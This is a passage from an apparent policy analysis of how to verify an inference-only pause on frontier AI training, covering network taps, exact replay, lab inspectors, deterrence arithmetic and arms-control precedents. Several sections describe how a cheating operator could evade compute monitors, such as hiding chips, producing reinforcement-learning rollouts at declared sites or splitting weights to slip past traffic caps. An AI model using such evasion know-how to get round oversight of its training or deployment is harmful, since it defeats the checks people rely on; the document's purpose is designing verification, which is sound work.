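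Operators would have a strong reason to help with installation, because each site would reopen once its checks worked. If the cost of a $10 billion site is spread over five years, each idle day costs about $5.5 million. If having $200 million of equipment ready in a warehouse shortened the shutdown by six weeks, the savings would cover the equipment's cost. This is a good reason to build and test the devices before anyone agrees to a pause. David (in Somerville) thinks that having the tools closer to ready would also make a treaty more likely.

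The main argument against a shutdown is that it would harm everyone who uses the services. Inspectors under pressure to let sites reopen could also approve half-finished checks. The parties could reduce this pressure by agreeing in advance which checks a site must pass and by keeping a few essential services running under constant supervision.

The order of reopening could also cause disputes. New buildings with simple wiring would probably be ready before old ones, so one country might get most of its computing power back while the other waited. The two sides could avoid this by reopening similar amounts of computing power at each stage. Sites that handle text should reopen before sites that handle video, because text sites can operate under much tighter traffic limits.

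#### Inspectors inside the laboratories

Choussat and Khoja (2026), both of the Center for AI Safety, argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that a slowdown can begin without any of this equipment. They propose that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could enter the offices and data centres, question staff, and read job logs, code, internal messages and records of chip use. They would see about as much as a company's head of information security but couldn't change anything.

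Choussat and Khoja expect this to be quick to arrange because AI companies already record most of what inspectors would need. They log their experiments to track chip time, and most also record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could use AI agents to search the records for possible violations, then investigate those themselves.

Inspectors who can read the logs and talk to staff could learn why somebody is running a program, whereas taps and replay can only identify the program. These inspectors could therefore enforce limits on AI research by approved models, on how long AI agents work without supervision, or on how much computing power a company uses internally. A secret training run would also be hard to hide from them, because it would occupy thousands of chips for weeks and the people involved would have to keep it out of their messages, budgets and conversations.

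But the inspectors would depend on records that the company controls. That may be good enough when a government inspects its own companies and can prosecute those that lie. If the government itself ordered the cheating, it could keep the secret jobs out of the logs and tell the staff what to say. Inspectors would then need independent evidence of what the chips were doing, which the taps and sensors are supposed to provide.

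Trade secrets are the other major problem. Choussat and Khoja reply that the secrets are already easy to steal, because employees change jobs, companies share breakthroughs on internal message boards, and states can bribe staff or break into networks. They are probably right that companies overestimate how well they protect their research. But an inspector with full access could legally read all of the material, while a thief gets only part of it and risks being caught.

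Those leaks could also weaken the pause. If a government runs a hidden site and its inspectors read a rival's code every day, the hidden site benefits from what they learn. Choussat and Khoja expect chip-sales records, satellite images and electricity data to rule out large hidden projects, but existing records may leave around a million chips untraced.

It might be easier to accept a narrower arrangement in which inspectors work in the data centres and can read the job logs, but not the code, the weights or the company's messages. A log entry listing a job's size, duration and declared purpose reveals much less than the program itself. Inspectors could no longer judge research projects, but they could still question any job that used many chips for a long time. If the backend network were also unplugged, a false log entry would be less useful to a cheat, because large training runs would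 be much slower.

For an agreement signed soon, this looks like the best way to start. The parties could keep a limited number of sites open under these conditions, switch off the rest, and reopen those as technicians install the taps. Governments could practise on their own companies first. No AI company has yet hosted inspectors from a rival state, but a domestic trial would at least show what the logs omit and how many people the checks require.

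### Staff, parts and money

Finding enough people is likely to be a problem. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five full-time employees. If each site had four such posts and five technicians, it would need 25 people, and 200 sites would need 5,000. These numbers are illustrative, but the field is far smaller than that. About 40 people attended the workshop Cankaya describes in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, and just over 100 attended the larger *AViD Workshop 2026*.

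Many of the inspectors could be ordinary technicians and security staff with a few months' training. The specialists who design the system are harder to find. Cankaya asks for experts in data-centre networks, optics, cryptography and hardware security, and people who have built high-speed trading equipment. Cankaya also lists diplomats, veterans of arms-control verification and people who know the Chinese AI industry. Cankaya says that mainland China has essentially no community working on AI treaty verification, although Chinese and foreign researchers wrote a joint paper on the subject in 2026. Each government would need experts it trusts, so it couldn't borrow them from the other side.

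Engineers can build small demonstrations from parts already on the market. They can make the taps from programmable network cards, which are easier to experiment with, or from chips with reconfigurable circuits (FPGAs), which offer better security. A treaty would require far more devices. If all 20.2 million frontier AI chips were in racks of 72, fitting one tap per rack would take about 280,000 taps, plus spares for each side to take apart. Older racks hold fewer chips, so they would raise the number. Manufacturers are unlikely to prepare for orders of that size without a buyer.

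Operators must also provide accurate wiring plans, accept interruptions while technicians work, store the traffic records, and keep the encryption keys that make those records readable. Some of this conflicts with their own security plans. Participants at Cankaya's workshop found that the strictest security standard under discussion for AI companies, meant to keep out the most capable states, calls for encryption that could interfere with the taps. They discussed workarounds and also wanted to be sure that the monitoring equipment wouldn't give hackers a new way in.

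Commercial customers could help pay for development, because they also want to know which model they are using. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, the proof system discussed earlier, mainly as a way for a provider to prove that an answer came from the promised model, not a cheaper substitute. Anthropic developed the system with outside researchers, including cryptographers at the Swiss university EPFL, and adds that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. Commercial customers are less likely to pay for tamper-proof taps or sealed rooms, which are useful mainly when the two sides are rivals.

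For now, the visible support comes from a small group of non-profits, companies and public bodies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, initiated the workshop that Cankaya describes. FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety hosted the larger workshop in May 2026, and its publicity also carries the logo of Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. Public money supports the institute that tests Lucid's equipment, and Anthropic contributes staff and research fellows to the work on proofs. None of these organisations gives a budget in its announcements, and Cankaya says shortages of money and skilled people are holding the field back.

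## Failed checks and the comparison with arms-control inspection

A replay may fail to match the record because of cheating, a hardware fault or a software error, and the mismatch alone doesn't show which. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. An operator can cheat and blame the equipment if the verifier always accepts malfunction as an explanation, but if the verifier treats every bug as a violation, false accusations will soon cause the agreement to collapse.

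### Finding the cause of a mismatch

Random memory errors are too rare to explain many failed checks. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found up to 30 errors per billion device-hours. A site with 200,000 chips runs for 4.8 million chip-hours a day, so it would have about one error a week if each chip counts as one device. An auditor who samples 3,000 of the site's 17 billion daily requests would almost never pick an answer that one of these errors had corrupted.

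Lasting faults are more likely to show up in the checks. An error that changes a stored weight can spoil every answer until somebody reloads the model. One rack with this problem would produce about one in 2,800 of the site's answers, so a day's 3,000 checks would have roughly a two-in-three chance of including at least one answer from it. Some chips also have defects that occasionally make them give wrong answers.

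Each cause should leave a different pattern:

| Cause | Likely pattern | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Random error in one calculation | A single record fails | Check neighbouring records, which should all pass |
| Defective chip or damaged weights | Failures come from one machine | Run known jobs on that machine |
| Wrongly logged software | Failures begin at the same time on many machines | Replay with other approved versions |
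| Faulty replay computer | Records fail on one replay computer and pass on the others | Repeat on different hardware |
| Undeclared work | Failures that nothing above explains | Inspect the machine and its records on site |

With exact replay, an operator could not blame a failed check on rounding. But the verifier would still identify undeclared work mainly by ruling out other causes, and a cheating operator would try to make it look like a fault. Inspectors should therefore take a suspect machine out of service and test it themselves instead of accepting the operator's diagnosis. If an operator's machines keep failing audits but then pass every test, the operator should have to explain why.

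### When cheating stops being worth the risk

A government that has signed an agreement and wants to keep its benefits has to avoid getting caught cheating, so the verifier doesn't have to make cheating impossible. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) call such a party a covert adversary, meaning one that will break the rules if it can, but not if it is likely to be exposed. They were writing about cryptography, where earlier work mostly assumed that parties would either follow the protocol or do anything to break it.

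Their guarantee includes a number ε, called the deterrence factor, which is above 0 and at most 1. If a strategy would let someone cheat successfully with probability p, the honest parties detect the cheating with probability at least ε·p. With ε = 0.5, a cheating strategy that is certain to succeed has at least a 50% chance of being detected. This guarantee is weaker than preventing all cheating, but it can be provided much more efficiently.

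Cankaya applies the idea to data centres. The threat of exposure deters cheating when

d × C > G

where d is the chance of detection, C is the cost of being caught and G is the expected gain.

Suppose a government thinks that a secret training run would be worth $100 billion to it. Exposure would cost it $150 billion, in lost trade and in the progress its rival would make after resuming training. The government will hold back if d is above 100 ÷ 150, or 67%. This assumes that it keeps the new model even if the other side finds out. If the verifier detects the run early enough to stop it, the government gains only when it escapes detection. The condition then becomes

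d × C > (1 − d) × G

and d has to be above only 100 ÷ 250, or 40%. Aumann and Lindell make a similar distinction. Under their strictest definition, a cheat who gets caught learns nothing, and they compare the looser versions to letting a bank robber keep the money.

The table keeps the gain at $100 billion and varies the cost of being caught. All of these sums are invented.

| Cost of being caught | Detection needed if the cheat keeps the model | Detection needed if the verifier stops the run in time |
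|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | No chance of detection is high enough | 67% |
| $150 billion | 67% | 40% |
| $400 billion | 25% | 20% |

No amount of monitoring will deter a cheater who can keep the model and would lose less by being caught than the model is worth. Early detection and heavier penalties both help a great deal.

Being able to prove a violation to other governments matters as much as detecting it. If the verifier detects 90% of violations but can convince other governments of only half of those, only 45% of violations are both detected and proven. In the basic version of Aumann and Lindell's model, a party that catches another cheating can't prove it to an outsider. *Calling Out Cheaters* adds a certificate that the honest party can publish without revealing its own secrets, and that nobody can forge to frame an innocent party. Signed hashes and a signed verdict from the sealed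 room could serve a similar purpose for data centres. They would prove that a record failed its check, but not that anybody meant to cheat.

The model is limited because nobody can reliably estimate the value of a lead in AI, and because the risk of exposure won't deter a government that is ready to leave the agreement openly. Cankaya also warns that an attacker could rehearse on a private copy of the monitoring equipment, so the true chance of detection may be lower than public tests suggest. Using several unrelated checks reduces this danger, since the attacker would have to defeat all of them at once, every time.

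### From a repeat challenge to an inspection

Most alarms will be false, so the early steps of an investigation should take little time and effort. Suppose 200 sites each face 3,000 checks a day, and one in 10,000 checks of honest records fails. Inspectors would get about 60 false alarms a day. If one site falsifies 0.1% of its records, it adds about three real alarms a day, so fewer than one alarm in twenty is real. Now suppose, as a guess, that repeating each failed check on different hardware clears 99% of the false alarms. Fewer than one false alarm a day would remain, alongside the three real ones.

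Cankaya wants the parties to learn from tests which false alarms are typical, and to agree on an investigation that always ends by attributing the mismatch to technical error or malice. Baker and colleagues list responses to ambiguous evidence, from a polite question to switching off data centres. Together these suggest a procedure like this:

1. The sealed room repeats the check on a different computer, which should take hours.
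2. The operator explains the mismatch and may correct the logged settings. It can't change the record, because the verifier already has the hashes. The parties should limit the number of corrections, or the operator could keep trying settings until one happened to fit.
3. The verifier checks many more records from the same machine and the same period.
4. Inspectors visit the site, seal the machine, check its cables and serial numbers, run known jobs on it and question the technicians.
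5. The operator reveals more. The sealed room might give reasons as well as a verdict, or a few named people might read the disputed records. As a last resort, the verifier's inspectors read the operator's code.
6. If the danger looks serious, the operator switches off the suspect racks or the whole site while the investigation continues.
7. A standing commission of experts from both sides decides whether the cause was a fault, careless record-keeping or a deliberate violation.

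For cases where the commission reaches no clear answer, Baker and colleagues suggest a partial penalty, so that an operator can't carry out a serious violation as a series of ambiguous ones. Investigations also take up the operator's time, which gives it a reason to keep its records in order.

The steps need deadlines because hidden training could continue while they are under way. By the earlier estimate, 5,000 chips could reach the draft treaty's limit in about six days, so a month of correspondence would be too slow.

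The parties also have to decide what a refusal means. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can presume that a state which won't cooperate is breaking the rules. Iraq shows the danger of relying on that presumption. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that Saddam Hussein kept obstructing UN inspectors because he was concerned they would expose his security apparatus to foreign enemies. After the American-led invasion in 2003, search teams found none of the weapons stockpiles that American intelligence had expected. It would be safer to treat refusal as a breach in itself, with a fixed penalty such as switching off the racks concerned, than as proof of secret training.

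A hostile verifier could raise false disputes to learn the operator's secrets. The obvious protection is a yearly limit on visits and disclosures.

### Nuclear tests and the argument over three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union argued over such a limit while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some of the suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three visits a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) stresses in *Proving the Negative* that neither number came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government could accept. Inspections also created opportunities for spying.

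Suppose there were 70 unexplained tremors a year and inspectors chose which ones to visit at random. Three visits would give a 4% chance of reaching any particular tremor, and seven would give 10%. The figure of 70 is hypothetical, but with any similar number, neither offer would have provided much assurance unless other intelligence guided the choice. The talks failed, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors. An inference-only agreement would depend less on a quota of visits, because machines could make thousands of checks a day without anyone visiting the site.

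American research on detecting nuclear tests had begun in 1959 as Project Vela. It paid for more than 100 standard seismic stations around the world, satellites to detect explosions in the air and in space, and some experimental explosions. One of these explosions, in 1966, showed that setting off a blast in a large underground cavity made its seismic signal about 70 times weaker. Daley describes how both sides of the American debate over a full test ban used this effect. Opponents of a ban chose the assumptions that made the effect easiest to exploit, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to exploit unnoticed. Measuring the effect wasn't enough to settle how much risk was acceptable.

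In September 1979 a Vela satellite recorded a double flash, the usual sign of a nuclear explosion, over the ocean south of Africa. A White House panel concluded that it was probably not a nuclear explosion, but many intelligence analysts disagreed. The case remains unresolved, and no government has admitted responsibility. Investigators had only one reading from an ageing satellite and no site to visit. After a failed check at a data centre, stored records should give investigators much more evidence.

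A different dispute shows how a false alarm can damage a treaty. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably violated the limit. Many seismologists replied that rock under the main Soviet test site carried shock waves better than rock in Nevada, so the American method made Soviet explosions look larger than they were.

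In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union each used their own instruments to measure a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The Americans placed a cable in a hole near the bomb and estimated the size of the blast from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. Scientists compared the results with seismic readings. Two years later the governments agreed on detailed inspection rules, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty came into force, 16 years after it was signed.

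American and Chinese engineers could run a similar experiment by fitting taps and replay computers to one of the other side's racks. They would learn how often honest work fails the checks before either country had to decide whether to base an accusation on a failure.

### Counting missiles

The treaties on long-range missiles relied on declarations and occasional inspections. Under START, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, each type of missile counted as carrying an agreed number of warheads, and inspectors could check that a particular missile carried no more. Its successor, New START, let each country deploy up to 700 missiles and bombers with up to 1,550 warheads. The two sides exchanged lists of missiles with their serial numbers and locations, and each could make 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads.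 The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design.

The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections under New START before the pandemic interrupted them in 2020, and the visits never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* (Rakotoarimanga, 2026) describes the treaty as the last binding arrangement that gave the two countries a view of each other's strategic nuclear forces. The inspections worked while both governments wanted them to, but they couldn't keep the governments in the agreement.

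Inspectors have also had to tell permitted equipment from forbidden equipment that looked much the same. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* explains that the two missiles had an identical first stage. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so American inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons outside the closed canister. The power dip at the end of a training step might similarly help inspectors tell training from inference in a data centre, but an operator can change how its software uses power much more easily than an army can change how many neutrons a warhead emits.

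### Nuclear plants and accounts that don't quite balance

Safeguards on civilian nuclear plants are a closer match, because the plants have a legitimate purpose but the material in them could also be used in bombs. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors measure samples, put seals and cameras on equipment, and compare the results with the declared accounts.

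Inspectors also check the design of each plant. The state submits drawings, and inspectors compare them with the building during construction and at intervals afterwards. They do this because an extra pipe could carry material around the measuring points, much as an extra cable could carry data around a tap.

An AI agreement would need its own versions of two numbers that the IAEA uses. One is roughly how much material a first bomb would take, which the IAEA sets at 8 kilograms for plutonium. The other is how quickly inspectors should notice that this amount is missing, about a month for separated plutonium. For AI, the parties might choose an amount of training computation and the number of days a cheat would need to reach it.

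Such targets are hard to meet at large plants by accounting alone. At a plant that separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1% leaves about 80 kilograms unaccounted for, enough for ten bombs. The IAEA therefore also relies on seals, cameras and design checks. Accounting for spare chip capacity has the same weakness.

The worst failures of arms-control inspection involved places that states hadn't declared. Baker (2023) notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, because the system concentrated on declared facilities. Governments then strengthened the rules, and many states accepted an additional agreement that makes it much easier for inspectors to visit suspicious sites.

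Two later cases show how attribution can fail or succeed. In 1992 laboratory tests suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The IAEA asked to inspect two more sites, but North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a bomb in 2006. In 2003 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium on equipment in Iran. Iran said the particles came from contaminated parts it had bought abroad. The IAEA obtained similar parts from Pakistan, where Iran's parts had originated, and reported in 2005 that the evidence largely supported this explanation. The investigation took about two years, which would likely be too long to spend on each serious mismatch during a pause on training.

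### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory. The accused state can't refuse, and the Convention's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The host can protect unrelated secrets by covering equipment, removing papers and logging off computers.

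No member used this tool in the Convention's first 25 years, though it looks powerful. A government that demands an inspection makes a public accusation, may have to reveal its intelligence, and looks foolish if inspectors find nothing. Members have used less confrontational methods instead. During routine inspections, inspectors watched members destroy all their declared stockpiles, a job that ended in 2023. After chemical attacks in Syria, which had joined the Convention in 2013, members set up a team to identify who was responsible.

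Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, proposes challenge inspections for suspected secret data centres. They suit that purpose fairly well. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a host up to 108 hours after inspectors enter the country before it must let them into the site, and emptying a building of 10,000 chips in that time would be difficult to hide. Challenge inspections are much less useful for finding a forbidden program, which an operator could delete before the inspectors arrived. An AI agreement would also have to change the Convention's rule that lets a host log off computers. It could instead require the operator to leave the machines untouched, or to hand over hashes of their memory as soon as it receives the inspection demand.

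The parties could choose some sites for surprise visits by lottery, so a visit would not suggest guilt or cause the political damage of an accusation.

### Electronics that neither side trusts

Nuclear inspectors have faced a version of the sealed-room problem. A radiation detector can show whether a closed container holds plutonium from a weapon, but its full readings would also reveal secrets about the weapon's design. The proposed solution is an information barrier, a computer in a sealed housing that reads the detector and turns on a green light if the object meets agreed criteria or a red light if it doesn't. The host has to trust that the computer doesn't store or send the readings, and the inspector has to trust that it doesn't show green every time.

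The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such equipment from 1996 to 2002. Engineers built prototypes then and later, but none has entered service under an arms-control treaty. Researchers at Princeton built a device around the processor from the Apple II, a 1970s home computer. The chip is simple enough to examine under a microscope, and nobody would have had a reason to sabotage it when it was made. Brotz, Fernandez and DeLand warned in *The Benefits and Challenges of Active Monitoring* (2013) that a treaty on individual warheads, including those in storage, could be difficult and expensive to verify with inspections like those under New START.

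An attempt to agree on a shared AI chip would probably go worse, because an AI chip has billions of transistors. The sealed room removes the need for a shared chip, but its computers still have to run a whole AI model, which is far more complicated than deciding between a green light and a red one.

### What carries over to data centres

The basic methods of arms-control inspection also work well for data centres. States declare what they have, inspectors check a sample, and covers or sealed computers protect secrets. The scale is less of an obstacle than it first appears, because most frontier AI chips sit in large groups. There are over 20 million of these chips, compared with the 700 missiles and bombers that each side could deploy under New START. The IAEA already has more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations under safeguards.

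Inspections are harder to accept for data centres than for missiles because data centres have customers and lose money whenever an investigation takes racks out of service. Scher adds that governments own nuclear weapons, whereas private companies own most AI, and that people don't yet agree that AI is dangerous. Companies would have reason to lobby against every new inspection.

The biggest technical difference from arms control is that software can change what a chip is used for in seconds. Plutonium is rare and gives off radiation, and converting a plant to make it takes time and leaves traces. A chip can switch from inference to training and back again before inspectors arrive. Surprise visits therefore can't detect violations as they do in arms control, and continuous records have to replace them.

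Late detection is much less useful when a model can be copied. Inspectors watched the two superpowers destroy nearly 2,700 missiles under the 1987 treaty, and each country knew that those missiles were gone. But if a verifier discovers a forbidden model after training, the operator can delete it in front of inspectors and keep a copy on a disk elsewhere. Daley argues that a system which detects training only after it has finished provides information rather than a warning. This is a strong reason to enforce an inference-only rule with checks that can raise an alarm within hours or days, such as power sensors, as well as with replay weeks later.

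### Two readings of the precedents

Baker's 2023 paper is the most detailed case for confidence. It covers treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet or Russian weapons, and test bans. The strongest inspection system in each group has no known major failure and detected the few known attempts at serious violations, though the record can't include violations that nobody found. The weaker systems that came first did fail, and governments improved them. The superpowers also allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones.

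Baker concludes that the main foreseeable difficulties with AI would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed, if governments prepare. Governments would need affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and a limited inspection system they could expand quickly. Baker was thinking of features built into the chips, which rival states may not trust, but the argument for starting small applies equally to taps and replay.

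Harack and colleagues similarly think that states could verify rules on data-centre computing after a few years of serious work, though not today. Their analysis assumes, among other things, that spreading training over many small data centres reduces efficiency only slightly. They also quote George Shultz, then US Secretary of State, who told senators considering the 1987 missile treaty that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification". *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites the nuclear and chemical treaties as models for a pause on large training runs. Scher makes the more modest claim that the precedents show such an agreement isn't a crazy idea, but not that it would be easy.

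Daley draws three warnings from the same history:

- **Evidence of compliance often comes with secrets.** Missile silos are easy to count from outside. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who checks it may learn trade secrets. Daley places data centres somewhere between the two.
- **Better monitoring can also mean better spying.** AI tools that find violations in the records could also work out how a laboratory operates, and a rival can store today's data for tomorrow's tools.
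- **Politicians decide how much verification is enough.** Opponents of an agreement can present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify it.

Daley's main point is that these problems make each other worse. Fear of spying leads a government to restrict access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic critics use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying.

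Daley had a different agreement in mind, under which training above a threshold would continue if the parties declared and monitored it. Under an inference-only rule, inspectors have a narrower question to answer, and a sealed room that outputs only yes or no would address much of the first warning. The second would remain, since even a stream of hashes can show when a site is busy. The third applies in full, as the 0.1% and 5% estimates of undeclared compute could easily lead to a dispute like the one over three inspections or seven.

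Daley recommends measuring what each monitoring method reveals, having independent teams test the claimed ways of cheating, and starting joint experiments before governments fix their positions. The scientists who developed the monitoring methods for the 1996 test-ban treaty worked together for two decades beforehand. AI is developing too fast for that, so Daley suggests short rounds of testing, perhaps unofficial at first.

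Others doubt that the comparison should guide policy at all. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, calls it a "category error" to count and cap AI like a class of weapons, because AI is a general-purpose technology and countries compete over the chips, factories and talent behind it. This is a fair objection to a treaty that tried to count "AI", but it applies less to a rule about what particular chips may compute. NIPP also argues that China is behind and would gain by slowing everyone else down, and inspection cannot resolve such doubts about motives.

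The recent history of arms control isn't encouraging either. According to AMC Insights (2026), a Swedish university publication, nearly 40% of arms-control agreements have no oversight, and verified agreements have been declining for thirty years. A companion article in AMC Insights (2026) finds that oversight often, but not always, increases with the danger of the weapon. It also suggests that AI rules are most feasible with less intrusive checks. But an inference-only pause between rivals would need some of the most intrusive checks ever tried.

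The two readings differ partly over how much a government could gain by cheating. Scher thinks a superintelligence its makers couldn't control would destroy them along with everyone else. A government that believed this would see little to gain from cheating, and even moderate odds of detection might deter it. Daley considers the possibility that a large enough lead would bring a lasting, decisive advantage. A government that expected such an advantage might accept almost any penalty, and the leader in the race would have little reason to let inspectors in.

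## How far an inference-only rule would slow AI, and the alternatives

Even if both governments let inspectors in and every check works, so that declared data centres do almost no training, AI could still improve. A cheater may have hidden chips, declared chips can produce training data for use on those hidden chips, and researchers may find training methods that need fewer chips.

Hidden chips limit what any check on declared sites can achieve. If a cheat hides a share h of its chips, and the checks make training s times slower on the rest, it keeps this fraction of its former training capacity:

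h + (1 − h) ÷ s

One forum writer suggests aiming for s = 1,000. At that level, a cheat that hid 0.1% of its chips would keep about 0.2% of its capacity, a 500-fold cut. If it hid 5%, it would keep 5.1%, a 20-fold cut, and stricter checks on the declared sites would hardly change that. Both hidden shares are among the rough estimates of undeclared compute given earlier.

The formula assumes that declared chips can't help with training that happens elsewhere. For reinforcement learning, they can.

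### Why reinforcement learning is the hard case

Most of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into producing rollouts, which is inference. A developer evading the rule could therefore produce the rollouts at a large declared site and do only the weight updates at a small hidden one.

The 2026 Alignment Forum analysis behind the 5% figure considers a developer that trains on hidden chips using rollouts from its declared ones. The hidden chips couldn't process every rollout, but they might not need to. Several papers suggest that most rollouts teach a model very little, and that training on only the most informative 5% gives similar progress. The analysis concludes that the developer might keep training about as efficiently as before. If so, the 20-fold cut would largely disappear for this kind of training.

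If an approved model produces the rollouts, every output will replay correctly and no check will fail, but the benefit to the cheat is limited. Suppose the approved model solves a certain kind of problem once in 100 attempts. The hidden site could train its own model on the successful attempts until that model solves such problems most of the time. To go much further, the improved model would have to attempt harder problems itself. Since it isn't on the approved list, the cheat would have to run it on the few hidden chips or smuggle it into the declared site.

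Smuggling it in gives the verifier several chances to stop the cheat. The new weights have to get into the racks, the model needs chip time that the operator can't explain, and its outputs have to leave although no replay can reproduce them. The analysis judged existing prototypes too weak to prevent this. It proposed three stricter measures, any one of which would probably make training impractical with today's methods:

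| Measure | What it would prevent | How close it is |
|---|---|---|
| Account for over 95% of computing or memory | Running an unlisted model on spare capacity | No robust demonstration |
| Wipe memory every few minutes | Keeping an unlisted model in a rack long enough to use it | One wipe takes an estimated 43 minutes |
| Reduce unexplained output to below 0.01% | Getting an unlisted model's rollouts out | About 0.5% in one test of inexact replay; exact replay could do much better |

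The 95% figure assumes that the developer has hidden 5% of its chips. If less than 5% of the computing at declared sites is unaccounted for, using it secretly adds little to what the hidden site can do alone. But if the developer has hidden only 0.1% of its chips, an unaccounted-for 5% at declared sites would provide nearly 50 times as much computing as the hidden site, and the verifier would need a much stricter figure.

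Requiring wipes every few minutes may be stricter than necessary at first. In the analysis's example, a model is split into 3 GB parts, each of which would take over eight hours to load under the tighter traffic cap of 100 KB a second. Hourly wipes would prevent that, though they would take up 42% of a rack's time at present speeds. Wipes every few minutes would also stop much smaller parts, but nobody is known to have split a near-frontier model that finely without losing much of its ability.

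The limit on unexplained output has the most room for error. In published experiments, reinforcement learning starts to work less well when developers keep only about one rollout in 16. A 0.01% limit would let out about one rollout in 10,000.

The analysis estimates that these measures could delay AI progress by at least a year if governments put them in place early enough, because developers would need about that long to find ways around them. This is one person's guess after studying the question for about a week. The analysis also suggests that a year might be enough for governments to get better security features onto the chips, which looks optimistic given the estimate of six to ten years for purpose-built verification chips.

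The writer first considered it an open question whether anyone could build such checks at short notice. In a later edit, the writer judged it feasible and expected prototypes of some measures within months, with proof of memory and replay the most likely to work. Cankaya's exact replays give the later view some support, but the full method has worked only on a small model.

The writer was much less hopeful about a pause that begins when AI systems are already doing most AI research. All three measures restrict communication, which slows training only because today's methods exchange so much data, and future methods might not. For example, someone who trips over a shoelace takes in a lot of sensation but only needs to remember to tie the lace next time. If AI researchers found similarly compact ways for models to share what they learn, communication limits would slow training much less. The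 writer still thought it plausible that the limits would cause a major slowdown.

### Small experiments and AI researchers

Researchers keep finding methods that reach the same ability with less computation. A training pause doesn't forbid them from thinking of new methods, so its effect on this progress depends on whether they can test those methods.

Many tests need fewer than eight H100 chips, as the research on Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 showed, and around 10^21 operations in total. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, eight H100s would perform that many operations in under four days. The draft treaty doesn't require anyone to register so few chips, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of this size. A hundred such clusters could run about 10,000 of these projects a year.

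Small tests can mislead, however. Scher reports that, according to people in the industry, many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large models. Other research found that several of the most important innovations help by different amounts at different scales. A secret laboratory with only small clusters would build up a list of promising ideas without knowing which would improve a frontier model. An inference-only rule makes it much harder to run the larger tests needed to find out.

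Approved models can supply research ideas and write the code to test them. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that growing use of inference will affect governance very differently depending on whether it serves outside users or feeds training inside the company. An inference-only rule treats both uses alike, so a company could legally use thousands of copies of an approved model for research.

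How much they could achieve without large experiments is disputed, and Scher says that no public evidence settles it. A simple model from economics shows why the answer matters:

research speed = E^α × L^(1−α)

Here E is the computing power available for experiments and L is research labour, both relative to their levels before the pause. α, between 0 and 1, measures how much experiments matter. Suppose a pause cuts E to 0.05, while AI researchers raise L to 10. Suppose also that at normal speed, better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. The last column shows how many years better methods would take to make up for a 20-fold cut in training capacity, calculated as ln 20 ÷ (speed × ln 3).

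| How much experiments matter (α) | Research speed compared with before | Time to offset a 20-fold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8% | 32 years |
| 0.5 | 71% | 4 years |
| 0.2 | 350% | 9 months |

All the inputs are invented, and extra labour may replace experiments less well in practice than in the model. But the same pause could last a generation or fail within a year, depending on a number that nobody has measured well. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that as methods improve, more groups will have enough computing power to break an agreement.

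If a rule delays training runs but not the research behind them, unused ideas could build up and AI could advance in a sudden burst once training resumes. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls this build-up a "software overhang". A rival might also steal the ideas during the pause.

Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that delaying one large training run by six weeks, while research continues, would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. A strict inference-only rule should cause a considerably longer delay, because it also stops experiments that train small models on monitored chips. The estimate is a good reason not to add a general exemption for small training jobs.

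### Restricting the research itself

Governments could also forbid research that makes frontier models more capable. Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, published in June 2026, leaves open exactly what to ban and asks how other countries could check. It lists 28 mechanisms:

| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, sting operations |
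| Declared organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, AI review of code, advance registration of research plans, monitoring of work computers |
| Declared chips | 5 | Scanning what users ask models to do, allowing only approved models, reviewing training data |
| The spread of dangerous models and knowledge | 3 | Protecting weights and algorithms, not developing models that can automate AI research |

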